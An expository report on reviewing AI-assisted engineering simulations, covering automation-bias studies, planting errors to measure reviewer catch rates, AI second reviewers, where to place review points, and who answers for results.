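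Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, an engineer who has seen the cooling block might still accept the assistant's claim that the right end of the steel bar is insulated. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the engineer might deal with all three of the assistant's warnings about the mesh but never look at the right end. Silent errors produce no warning, so they mostly lead to errors of omission.

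Complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the early experiments and found complacency when people had several tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias also affected both groups, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. An engineer who reviews set-ups between meetings and other projects works in the conditions that produce complacency.

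*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), another early review, concentrated on software that helps doctors make decisions. In most studies the software improved overall performance, but the errors it introduced often went unrecognised. Neither review covers language models, which can also generate arguments for their answers.

### What wrong advice does to professionals

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

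The doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so the difference on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from wrong advice but can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

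In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these, so they weren't simply deferring to the assistant. But they kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support the assistant's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where none did. The misleading sources weren't assigned at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder.

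An assistant that sets up simulations can mislead reviewers by citing a real page of the manual for a boundary condition that doesn't apply to the geometry being simulated. But citations can also help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited the relevant documents made people 5.3 percentage points more accurate at reviewing debt cases. They made 48 percent fewer errors in judging the debtor's address, which is easy to compare with a document. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. A reviewer can easily check a citation for a steel's conductivity, but usually not one for a turbulence model.

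### Expertise, time pressure and explanations

Expertise makes reviewers less likely to approve wrong results, but by less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

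| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment didn't use a language model, and the researchers chose the errors, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about any real product. Still, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

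Experts can also make the opposite mistake by rejecting correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience judged tutors' responses with the help of AI advice. The experienced tutors often overruled correct advice, while the others followed it more consistently, which made them more accurate. An organisation that measures only how often its experts overrule an assistant can't tell which of the two mistakes they are making.

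There is little evidence on time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of an important threshold. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7 percent may look low beside the dermatology results because it is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice. By the same measure, Chanda's doctors switched from a correct answer to the assistant's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2 percent.

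Explanations can help or harm, depending on their form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI. A bare diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses made no clear difference to accuracy.

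Radiologists shown the list followed a wrong first suggestion in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with about 25 to 31 percent in the other two AI groups, even though the list was meant to keep them from settling on one answer too early. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, since GPT-4's answers were right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

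### How far the results apply to simulation

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on how well people review simulation set-ups written by an AI assistant. Yang tested an AI judge, not human reviewers. The nearest comparison is with reviewing computer code.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 students, academics and software developers to write two short pieces of Java code, one alone and one with a language model. The researchers then planted errors in both, and in a third piece the participants had never seen. On average, participants found 11 percent more errors in their own code than in the code they wrote with the model, and they finished the search 20 percent faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well.

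An engineer who has worked with an assistant on a set-up is roughly like someone checking code they produced with the model. A colleague who receives the finished file is closer to someone reading unseen code. Both would probably find a smaller share of the errors than Oertel's participants did, because the participants knew there were errors and had only one short method to read. The planted errors were also changes to existing code, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, rather than omissions.

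Omissions are harder to notice. In Virk and Liu (2025), *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, ten marketing and sales professionals looked for flaws in AI-written data analyses. Virk and Liu warned them in every task that the AI often made mistakes and offered the best performers a bonus. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, and five of the ten noticed that it had tested only $1,000. In another, nobody noticed that the AI had left out variables it should have included. In a simulation, the equivalent would be a missing boundary condition or an unmodelled effect.

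Showing reviewers a list of the assistant's assumptions may not stop them from approving wrong results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display for a web-browsing agent that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study is small, but the same problem could plausibly occur in simulation, because a long assumption log can look complete even when it omits every default the assistant inherited.

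Working engineers may also show less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that much of the strong evidence comes from paid online participants with no stake in the answer, and that the evidence is much weaker when experts do a realistic version of their own job. An engineer can also test a suspicious simulation by rerunning it with one change, which a radiologist can't do with a patient.

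But working habits may cancel this advantage. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25 percent of 116 surveyed developers said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. Those who read more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) describes scientists who judged generated code by the model's own explanation of it, which is circular. So simulation reviewers are probably also prone to automation bias, but the percentages from medicine and programming can't be used to predict how many errors they would miss.

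### When a better assistant makes review less useful

This example uses invented numbers. A team has an assistant write 100 set-ups, and one engineer spends an hour reviewing each. Twenty set-ups are wrong, and the engineer catches 60 percent of them. The team later switches to a better assistant that gets only five wrong, but the engineer has come to trust it and now catches only 20 percent of the wrong set-ups.

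| | Earlier assistant | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong set-ups, of 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Share the engineer catches | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong set-ups caught | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong set-ups approved | 8 | 4 |
| Approved set-ups that are wrong | 9% | 4% |
| Hours of review per error caught | 8 | 100 |

The team is better off overall because half as many wrong set-ups get through. But the review now contributes almost nothing, since only five would have got through without it. If the engineer had still caught 60 percent of those five, only two would have got through.

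The improvement also disappears if the team uses the better assistant to run more simulations. With 300 set-ups, 15 would be wrong and 12 of those would pass the review, more than the original eight. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the same point about a review agency. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

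When an AI assistant improves, its reviewer could catch a smaller share of its errors for two reasons. One is that errors become rarer, and according to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, human inspectors miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. The other is that the assistant no longer makes the obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to see even if the reviewer is as careful as ever. The team needs to know which reason applies, because reminders and uninterrupted time may help a reviewer who has stopped looking, while catching hard-to-see errors requires better tests or a reviewer with different expertise.

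### Writing down an answer first

A reviewer can write down an expected result before opening the assistant's report. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. The doctors in Chanda's study all committed to an answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the assistant contradicted.

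Writing down the expected number takes just a few minutes, but it helps only if the reviewer doesn't revise it until a run or a calculation has explained any disagreement with the simulation's result.

An independent hand calculation should work better than a guess, because it gives the reviewer reasons to stand by their answer. It would have exposed the wrong shear force calculated for the Sleipner platform. No controlled experiment seems to have measured how many errors hand calculations catch in simulation review. They can take from a few minutes to most of a day, and people tend to avoid checks that take effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so required extra work. It therefore seems sensible to require a hand calculation only for the quantity of interest,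 and to make sending a set-up back as easy as approving it.

### Planting errors

A team can also put known errors into some of the set-ups and count how many the reviewer finds. Only this remedy measures the catch rate directly. Because the team chooses the errors, it can keep them equally difficult each time, so that a falling catch rate suggests the reviewer has become less careful.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the engineer finds six of ten planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The team can narrow this range by combining results from several months.

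The planted errors should include missing items as well as wrong values. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Every reviewer missed the same seven errors, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information rather than adding a mistake.

Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Ten planted errors would triple the number in the better assistant's batch, from five to 15. It is reasonable to expect this to make reviewers more alert, but none of these studies tested it on simulation reviewers. Preparing the errors and reviewing the altered files takes time. Someone also has to keep the originals and check that no planted error remains in a file the team will use. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, though not when, or they may reasonably feel that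 their colleagues are trying to trick them.

### Asking for objections and showing uncertainty

An assistant's report often omits weaknesses that the assistant can identify when asked. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models business data that showed a correlation between two things but couldn't establish that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in at least 92 percent of answers when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18 percent when asked for practical advice. After a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships, that second figure rose to between 71 and 100 percent.

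Asking a model for reasons against a result is worthwhile and takes almost no effort. But the evidence was weak in all of Okumura's scenarios, so caution was always the right answer, and the experiment can't show whether the same request would make a model raise doubts about a sound result. If it does, a reviewer who gets ten objections to every simulation will soon stop reading them.

Giving people more to think about doesn't necessarily improve their judgement either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall improvement when people were given AI-written guidelines for checking a language model's answers, and those with guidelines did worse in the first round. In a follow-up by Virk and Liu, when the AI's method appeared as clear steps, eight of nine people noticed that it had tested only one price. Only four of nine noticed when each step also came with two alternatives, though the alternatives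 seemed to help with some other tasks. It is more useful to ask an assistant for one quick run that would give a different result if the set-up were wrong, because the reviewer then has a test to look at instead of another argument.

Showing uncertainty has better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, they saw a rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

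The doctors got both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light also gave them a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. A similar light for simulations would need only a few extra model calls, but the team would have to test whether set-ups that get a red light are wrong more often. If all the models overlook the same missing boundary condition, a green light could make the reviewer less likely to look for it.

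### Rotating reviewers

None of these studies tested whether rotating reviewers reduces automation bias. The argument for rotation is that people get used to a system, and a new reviewer has not had months of good results from the assistant. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports evidence that familiarity with a technology can lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts and accept wrong information from it, although other evidence suggests that experienced people rely on technology less.

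But a new reviewer doesn't know the project. Oertel and colleagues point out that someone reading unfamiliar code has to trace it and judge it against the task description, with no memory of how it was written. A newcomer to a complicated simulation might need a day to understand it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the regular reviewer and occasionally have someone else review a set-up independently, so that the team can compare their findings. Giving the regular reviewer uninterrupted time may help more, since Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people were doing several tasks at once.

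### Whether stricter review cancels the time saved

This checking takes up some of the time that the assistant saves. Ordinary review already uses some of that time, as Oertel's participants took longer to find errors in the language model's code than in their own. For low-stakes work, stricter review could easily take more time than it is worth.

The rule for delegating also applies here, and an example in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much the catch rate matters. An AI reviewer checks a draft of company accounts. Checking every line takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so a check that finds every error is worthwhile when the error rate is above 4.5 percent. The threshold rises to 7.5 percent if the check catches 60 percent of errors, and to 22.5 percent if it catches 20 percent. With the same times, reviewing the better assistant's set-ups, of which 5 percent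 are wrong, would be worthwhile only if the engineer caught at least 90 percent of the errors. If a missed error wasted 100 hours instead of ten, a catch rate of 9 percent would be enough.

Even an imperfect review is usually worth the time when a simulation influences an expensive decision, and an extra half-hour that raises the share of errors caught from 20 to 60 percent is worth even more. For a quick test that someone can repeat tomorrow, a review is often not worth the time. The team can then skip it, but the record should state that nobody checked the set-up, in case someone later reuses it for a more important decision.

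## Where to place human reviews and what AI reviewers can take over

A team that has time for only a few reviews has to decide when they will be most useful. An early review can stop an error before the assistant builds on it, but reviewers have more evidence if they wait. Software and a second AI can do some of the checking, which leaves people more time for the rest.

### Six points for a review

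Suppose an agent will simulate fifty heat sinks overnight, and an engineer will then have the best three made. The times below are rough estimates for a job of this size.

| Review point | What a reviewer can catch | Reviewer's time | What the team must redo if the error surfaces after the prototypes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Wrong question, missing effect, wrong fact about the apparatus | 20–60 minutes | Everything |
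| Plan | Unsuitable method, such as a steady calculation for a fan that switches on and off | 10–30 minutes | Set-up, runs and prototypes |
| Finished set-up | Wrong coefficient, boundary condition or shape | 1 hour | Runs and prototypes |
| Trial run of one design | Result of the wrong size or sign, heat that does not balance, missing output | 15 minutes | Runs and prototypes |
| Final result | Mesh too coarse, run too short, wrong ranking | 1–2 hours | Some runs, and prototypes |
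| Written claim | Wrong cause, conclusion too broad, failed runs left out | 10–30 minutes | Whatever people did because they believed it |

When an expert needed days to redo a set-up, an early mistake mostly wasted the expert's labour. An assistant can redo many set-ups in minutes, so the main losses are now computing time, reviewers' time and anything people did based on the wrong answer. If each run takes ten minutes, the engineer can skip reviewing the plan and review a trial run instead, which shows the set-up and its result together. If a run occupies a cluster for a week, both the plan and the set-up are worth reviewing before it starts. The specification needs a review in either case, because later checks compare the work with it.

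People can review a simulation's set-up faster if the file is short. Lekshmi P and Karanjkar (2026), in *On Integrating Resilience and Human Oversight into LLM-Assisted Modeling Workflows*, give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 connected machines. A full list would have 10,000 machines and about 40,000 connections, more than anyone will read, but a Python loop can describe the same grid in a few lines. They also found that language models made more mistakes in the long lists. Their assistant, FactoryFlow, writes the shorter kind of code and draws a block diagram for the user to approve. Software then checks for missing connections.

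More human reviews are not always better. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

### When MarkovSim asks the engineer

MarkovSim, the finite element assistant that asked seven questions about the compressed cube, has fixed review points and also rules for asking at other times. Lei and colleagues divided its work into three phases, each with its own agent:

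- **Task formulation.** The agent compares the request with a checklist and asks about anything missing or ambiguous until the engineer confirms the specification. It leaves details that don't affect the choice of method for later, so that the engineer doesn't face dozens of questions at once.
- **Planning.** The agent divides the job into steps, each with an objective, an approach and a way to check that it worked. It asks about decisions the specification does not settle, and the engineer has to approve the plan.
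- **Execution.** The agent builds each step on a temporary copy of the model. It checks that the commands run, then reads back properties such as the number of elements and looks at pictures of the loads and supports. A step joins the real model only after it passes.

During execution, the agent asks the engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision is important enough to need engineering judgement, or when a step still fails after a set number of attempts. Software can enforce the third rule by counting attempts. The first two depend on the agent recognising that it needs help, and assistants often fail to ask about missing details, so the two fixed approvals serve as a safeguard.

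### Eighteen runs and 134 reviews

Lei and colleagues tested MarkovSim on six published problems: an elliptical plate under pressure, a hemispherical shell with point loads, a membrane with a hot spot, an L-shaped bracket that buckles, a tapered beam under its own weight and a vibrating beam. MarkovSim attempted each problem three times, and a run passed if the requested number was within 10 percent of the published value. Sixteen of the 18 runs passed, with errors between 0.03 and 7.8 percent.

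The engineer reviewed the work 134 times, about seven times per run, and approved it 107 times. The other 27 reviews led to corrections, all about engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape a drawing implied, and none about the software. The bracket needed three or four corrections in every run, and the tapered beam needed none.

Most mistakes took little work to fix because the agent found them within the step where it made them. Eight faults stayed in the model until a later step exposed them. Repairing these took 17 attempts, and seven of the repairs worked.

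The eighth ended one of the two failed runs, the one on the elliptical plate. Each step was correct on its own, but the units in one did not match those in another. The agent noticed the mismatch only when it extracted the result, after building nearly the whole model. Its repair damaged the model, and the run ended without an answer. Checking units across all the steps could have caught the mismatch much earlier.

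In the other failed run, on the membrane with the hot spot, MarkovSim reported a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign. Its value was −0.98 times the published one, an error of −198 percent. The sign shows whether the metal is stretched or squeezed, and stretching can open a crack that squeezing would hold closed. The sign flipped when the agent extracted the stress, and the mistake passed the agent's own two checks and the engineer's review.

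This mistake is easy to miss because the output correctly contains both signs, even at a single point. A hot spot pushes outwards on the cooler metal around it, squeezing it in the direction of the push and stretching it at right angles. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know which direction the specification requires and predict the sign before looking at the output.

### The engineer was another AI

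Claude Opus 4.8 played the "engineer" in these reviews, and no human took part. It is a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which built the simulations. It had access to the problem statement, the model, the results, the pictures and the scripts, but not the published answers or the agent's notes on its failed attempts. It started each review afresh, and another agent checked the engineer's replies before passing them on.

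Lei and colleagues chose this arrangement because a human expert might know the published answers and could not review the same problem three times independently. Those are good reasons, but we cannot tell from the results how many corrections a human engineer would make or how many errors they would miss.

Human judgement plausibly matters for checking intent rather than software commands, because a solver reports a misspelled command but cannot determine that a load should point down. The 27 corrections support this less than they appear to. Lei and colleagues describe the AI engineer's replies as either approval or a correction at the level of intent, so the count was almost certain to include no software corrections.

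Sixteen runs passed without human help, which could also mean that a machine can supply some of this judgement. We don't know how many of those runs needed the AI engineer's corrections, because nobody ran MarkovSim without the AI engineer.

Both readings are probably right. In these problems, the intent was already in the text and drawings, so a second AI could compare a load with the drawing. An AI reviewer can check a simulation setup against intent that someone has written down, which is another reason for people to spend their time on the specification.

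### What automated checks caught in two recent studies

Two studies from November 2026 measured how much automated checks can catch. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude models build factory simulations without human help. Discrete-event simulation follows individual parts through a factory from one event to the next, such as a part reaching a machine. Of 243 attempts, 207 agreed with a reference model within preset margins, 6 reached a text-length limit, and the other 30 produced simulations that ran but gave wrong answers.

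Half of these 30 came from one task with an operator who takes breaks. The agents stopped the machines for the break but left the operator assigned to an unfinished part. The simulator counted the break as work, so the operator appeared busy 94 percent of the time instead of 88. Nine more came from a request which stated that demand had doubled. The model supplied with the request already included the doubled demand, and the agents doubled it again in all nine attempts.

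| Check | Wrong models caught | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model builds and runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 207 |
| Eight checks of its behaviour | 16 of 30 | 21 of 207 |

One of the eight checks, that no operator is busy while the machine is stopped, caught all 15 operator errors without a false alarm. But the researchers wrote the checks after seeing how the models failed, so the checks would probably catch fewer new kinds of error. When the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models, building and running the model exposed 4, the behaviour checks 11, and comparison with a reference model 32.

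In the other study, Taverniers and colleagues made 80 attempts to set up two carbon dioxide storage problems. When the language model had documentation and worked examples, the number of input files with a valid structure rose from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20, but none of the 20 produced an acceptable simulation. All 20 were acceptable once ordinary code corrected the files and calculated the starting pressures and well settings. The researchers had developed that code on the same two problems, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would work on others. Still, the result shows that a team can replace some repeated reviews with a calculation that an expert checks once.

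They also tested a language model as a critic on 12 pairs of valid and faulty input files. Each faulty file contradicted a stated requirement that the fixed checks did not cover. The critic found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 valid files and sent the other 11 to a person. If 5 of every 100 set-ups were wrong, a critic with these error rates would send about 92 of them to a person, and 87 of those would be fine. Its comments could still show the reviewer where to look. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) similarly concludes that language models may be useful for generating comments on research papers under human oversight but are not suitable for screening them.

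The critic found all 12 contradictions, but only seven of its 12 corrections passed the input checks, and one of those seven also changed an unrelated setting. It is safer to have a critic report problems without editing the file. Before relying on one, a team should test it on correct set-ups as well as faulty ones, because a critic that objected to everything would also have found all 12 contradictions.

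### When a second AI adds evidence

Two reviewers together miss an error with probability

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first has missed)

If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the last term is the second reviewer's usual miss rate. The term is higher if they tend to miss the same errors, and a second reviewer who misses every error the first one misses adds nothing.

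Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, or 57 percent, while two fresh Claude sessions found 43 percent, so adding a different model helped more than repeating the review with the same one. But GPT-5.4 missed 69 percent of the errors that Claude had missed, compared with 57 percent of all the errors, so the two models tended to miss the same errors.

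Some of the gain may also have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and a weaker model from another company was no better than the original model. A second pass by Claude in the same conversation did worse than one fresh session. Song used automatic matching to judge whether a review had found an error, so the exact counts are uncertain.

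Adding more reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), single verdicts were right about 66 percent of the time. The majority of five verdicts was right 77 percent of the time when the verdicts were independent, 71 percent when they shared a moderate common cause, and only 65 percent when their errors were strongly aligned.

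Such shared mistakes were common in the factory tasks. On the task with the operator's break, 15 of the 18 attempts made the same error, across two models and several sets of tools. On the task with the doubled demand, all nine attempts shared an error. Comparing two attempts at either task would usually have shown agreement on a wrong answer.

A team can make an AI reviewer more independent by giving it different information. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a reviewer that receives only the physics question and the finished analysis. It cannot see the prescribed method, the checklists or earlier reviews, so it can question the method. A separate reviewer applies the checklists. An AI reviewer can also collect new evidence. In *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations* (2026), the reviewer takes the claims that agents made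 while setting up a particle physics simulation and tests them by running the software where possible. This can help even when the reviewer uses the same language model as the agents, because the software's output does not depend on the model's judgement.

Building a second simulation from scratch gives stronger evidence, as one of Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's cases shows. Experts had published a simulation of a workshop that welds offshore wind turbine foundations. It gave 4.84 working days per foundation. An AI agent wrote three new simulations from a description of the workshop, and all three gave about 5.13 days. This agreement led the researchers to examine the published model, and they found that one operation reserved the wrong crane. The corrected model gave 4.98 days.

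Compared with the corrected figure, the three new simulations were about 3 percent too slow, and the experts' model had been about 3 percent too fast. The three simulations had followed a description that contained the same crane error. Nine simulations built from a corrected description all came within 0.4 percent of the corrected figure. The first three agreed with one another even though they were wrong, and the error was found because their results differed from the published model's. Each simulation took about 14 minutes and cost about $2, so a second build is affordable for any important decision.

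### AI reviews of results and written claims

A reviewer of a final result often has to judge whether a known weakness in the simulation changes the decision. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on this, using a deliberately less accurate simulator of computer systems. For half of the problems, the simulator's recommended design was still the best one, so a model that always chose it would score 50 percent. GPT-6 Sol scored 66 percent and Grok 4.7 scored 67. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well as they did with the accurate simulator, so the best models can already do much of this work, at least for computer systems.

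Both models tested on this scored lower when they were given the simulator's predictions or execution records in addition to its code and settings, so it makes sense to have an AI reviewer assess the set-up before it sees the result. Asking a model to review its own choice helped the strongest models but introduced new errors in several others.

Written claims need a separate check, even when every number is right. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) describes agents that reproduced published computational physics papers by running the calculations. A reviewer who read the resulting manuscript found an interpretation error and several faulty citations that running the code had not revealed.

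AI reviewers can look up citations and redo calculations. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 research papers to test 12 AI reviewers, including their own, Skepthical. Skepthical retrieves the cited papers, checks the mathematics with algebra software and recalculates numbers by running code. But its advantage in finding citation errors disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because ordinary language models have already learned that literature well.

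Any reviewer of a simulation report needs the files behind it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that of 24 automated research systems, 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. An assistant can save the seeds and run records automatically.

### A review plan for an exploratory study

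For the fifty heat sinks, a wrong answer would lead the engineer to waste a prototype or overlook a good design. They will measure the prototypes anyway, so a light review is enough.

| Review point | Software and AI | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The assistant lists missing values and ambiguities | Answers and confirms, 20 minutes |
| Plan | The assistant states its method in the specification | No separate review |
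| Set-up of one heat sink | A strong model from another company compares the file with the specification | Looks at labelled pictures and any mismatches, 15 minutes |
| Trial run | Code checks the heat balance | Compares the highest temperature with a hand estimate, 15 minutes |
| All fifty runs | Code checks every run and stops the batch if the same fault recurs | Steps in only if the batch stops |
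| Final result | The assistant repeats the best three on a finer mesh | Reviews the best three, five chosen at random and any flagged runs, 40 minutes |
| Written claim | Code matches each number with the output | Reads it, 10 minutes |

This takes the engineer 100 minutes, whereas spending an hour on each heat sink would take fifty hours. The mix of automatic checks, a random sample and flagged cases follows *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), which reserves full review for high-stakes claims. Nobody needs to watch the batch run either. *Agent-MD* (2026) describes a long series of molecular simulations that ordinary software ran to the end. A language model was available to handle unusual events but was never needed.

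The best three designs need a closer look because an error that exaggerates the cooling also moves a design up the ranking. The random sample is meant to catch faults that affect many runs. If a fault affects ten of the fifty runs, a sample of five has a 69 percent chance of including at least one of them. The chance drops to 10 percent if the fault affects only one run.

### A review plan for a safety-relevant study

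Now suppose the plastic clip on the steel bar holds the sensor that switches off an overheating heater, and the company will make ten thousand heaters. The question is how long the clip lasts if the cooling water stops.

Insulation is the correct boundary condition at the right end of the bar if no heat leaves there, although it was a mistake in the original problem. With the plate still at 100 °C, the middle of a carbon steel bar warms from 60 to 70 °C in about eight minutes. A stainless bar takes nearly half an hour, so the type of steel determines how soon the heater must switch off.

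| Review point | Software and AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An AI reviewer suggests failures that the team may have missed | The domain expert and a technician who knows the heater confirm every entry and identify the steel, 3 hours |
| Plan | The assistant gives a reason for each simplification | The expert approves the method and writes down the expected result, 1 hour |
| Set-up | A strong model from another company reviews it separately | The expert reads the whole file before seeing the AI's comments, 2 hours |
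| Trial run | The assistant checks the heat balance and refines the mesh and time steps | The expert compares the result with a hand calculation, 1 hour |
| Second build | A different model builds the simulation in different software | The expert explains every difference larger than the acceptable error, 2 hours |
| Final result | Code compares the simulation with a measurement | The technician stops the water on a real heater and records the clip's temperature, 1 day |
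| Written claim | An AI reviewer traces each number and lists conditions that nobody tested | A second expert decides whether the evidence supports the claim, 3 hours |

This plan takes about 12 hours of review and a day in the laboratory. A person must approve each stage before the next one starts. An AI reviewer can stop the work by objecting, but it can't give that approval in a person's place, because tests so far show that AI reviewers can make the same mistakes as the assistant.

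The team should also agree on the result they expect before measuring. The calculation ignores the heat that the cooling block absorbs as it warms up, so the clip on a real carbon steel bar should take longer than eight minutes to reach 70 °C. If it takes less time, something important is missing from the simulation, and the team should find out what before anyone uses the result.

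## Who answers for the result

The plan for the heater study assigns work to a domain expert, a technician, a second expert and several AI models. If a clip softens anyway and a heater catches fire, people will have to answer for it, because an AI model can't pay damages or lose a licence. Each person's responsibility should depend on what they could know and check.

### What each person can know and check

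| Role | Can be expected to know | Can be expected to check |
|---|---|---|
| Requester, who needs the answer | What the result is for and what a failure would cost | That the specification asks the right question |
| Operator, who runs the assistant | What the assistant received, ran and changed | That the files match the specification and the report mentions every failed run |
| Reviewer | The physics and the method | The assumptions, the set-up, and the size of the result |
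| Signer | Who checked what, and how | That the evidence is strong enough for the decision |
| Software maker | Defaults, known defects and test results | That the solver solves the equations it receives, and how often the assistant makes mistakes in tests |

One person often has several of these roles. The owner of a small workshop may have all but the last. Having the requester also run the assistant does little harm, but an operator who is the only one to review the set-up will tend to miss whatever they missed the first time.

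The software maker can answer for its product but not for the whole result, because it can't know whether the cooling water really holds the block at 20 °C. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, goes further in its position statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It proposes that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

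NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires project managers to record who is responsible for each requirement, and that person may differ from one requirement to the next. Any team can do the same by writing a name beside each entry in the table before the work starts. This also shows any unfilled roles.

### How risk determines the evidence

ASME published V&V 40 in 2018 as a standard for judging simulations of medical devices. The FDA recommends it in FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), and NASA (2026) notes that V&V 40 adapts several concepts from NASA's own standard. The method has five steps:

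1. State the question that the decision depends on, such as "Will this implant break?"
2. Define the context of use, which is the part the simulation plays in answering that question, alongside any tests or other evidence.
3. Judge the model influence, meaning how much the answer relies on the simulation compared with the other evidence.
4. Judge the decision consequence, meaning how much harm a wrong decision could do.
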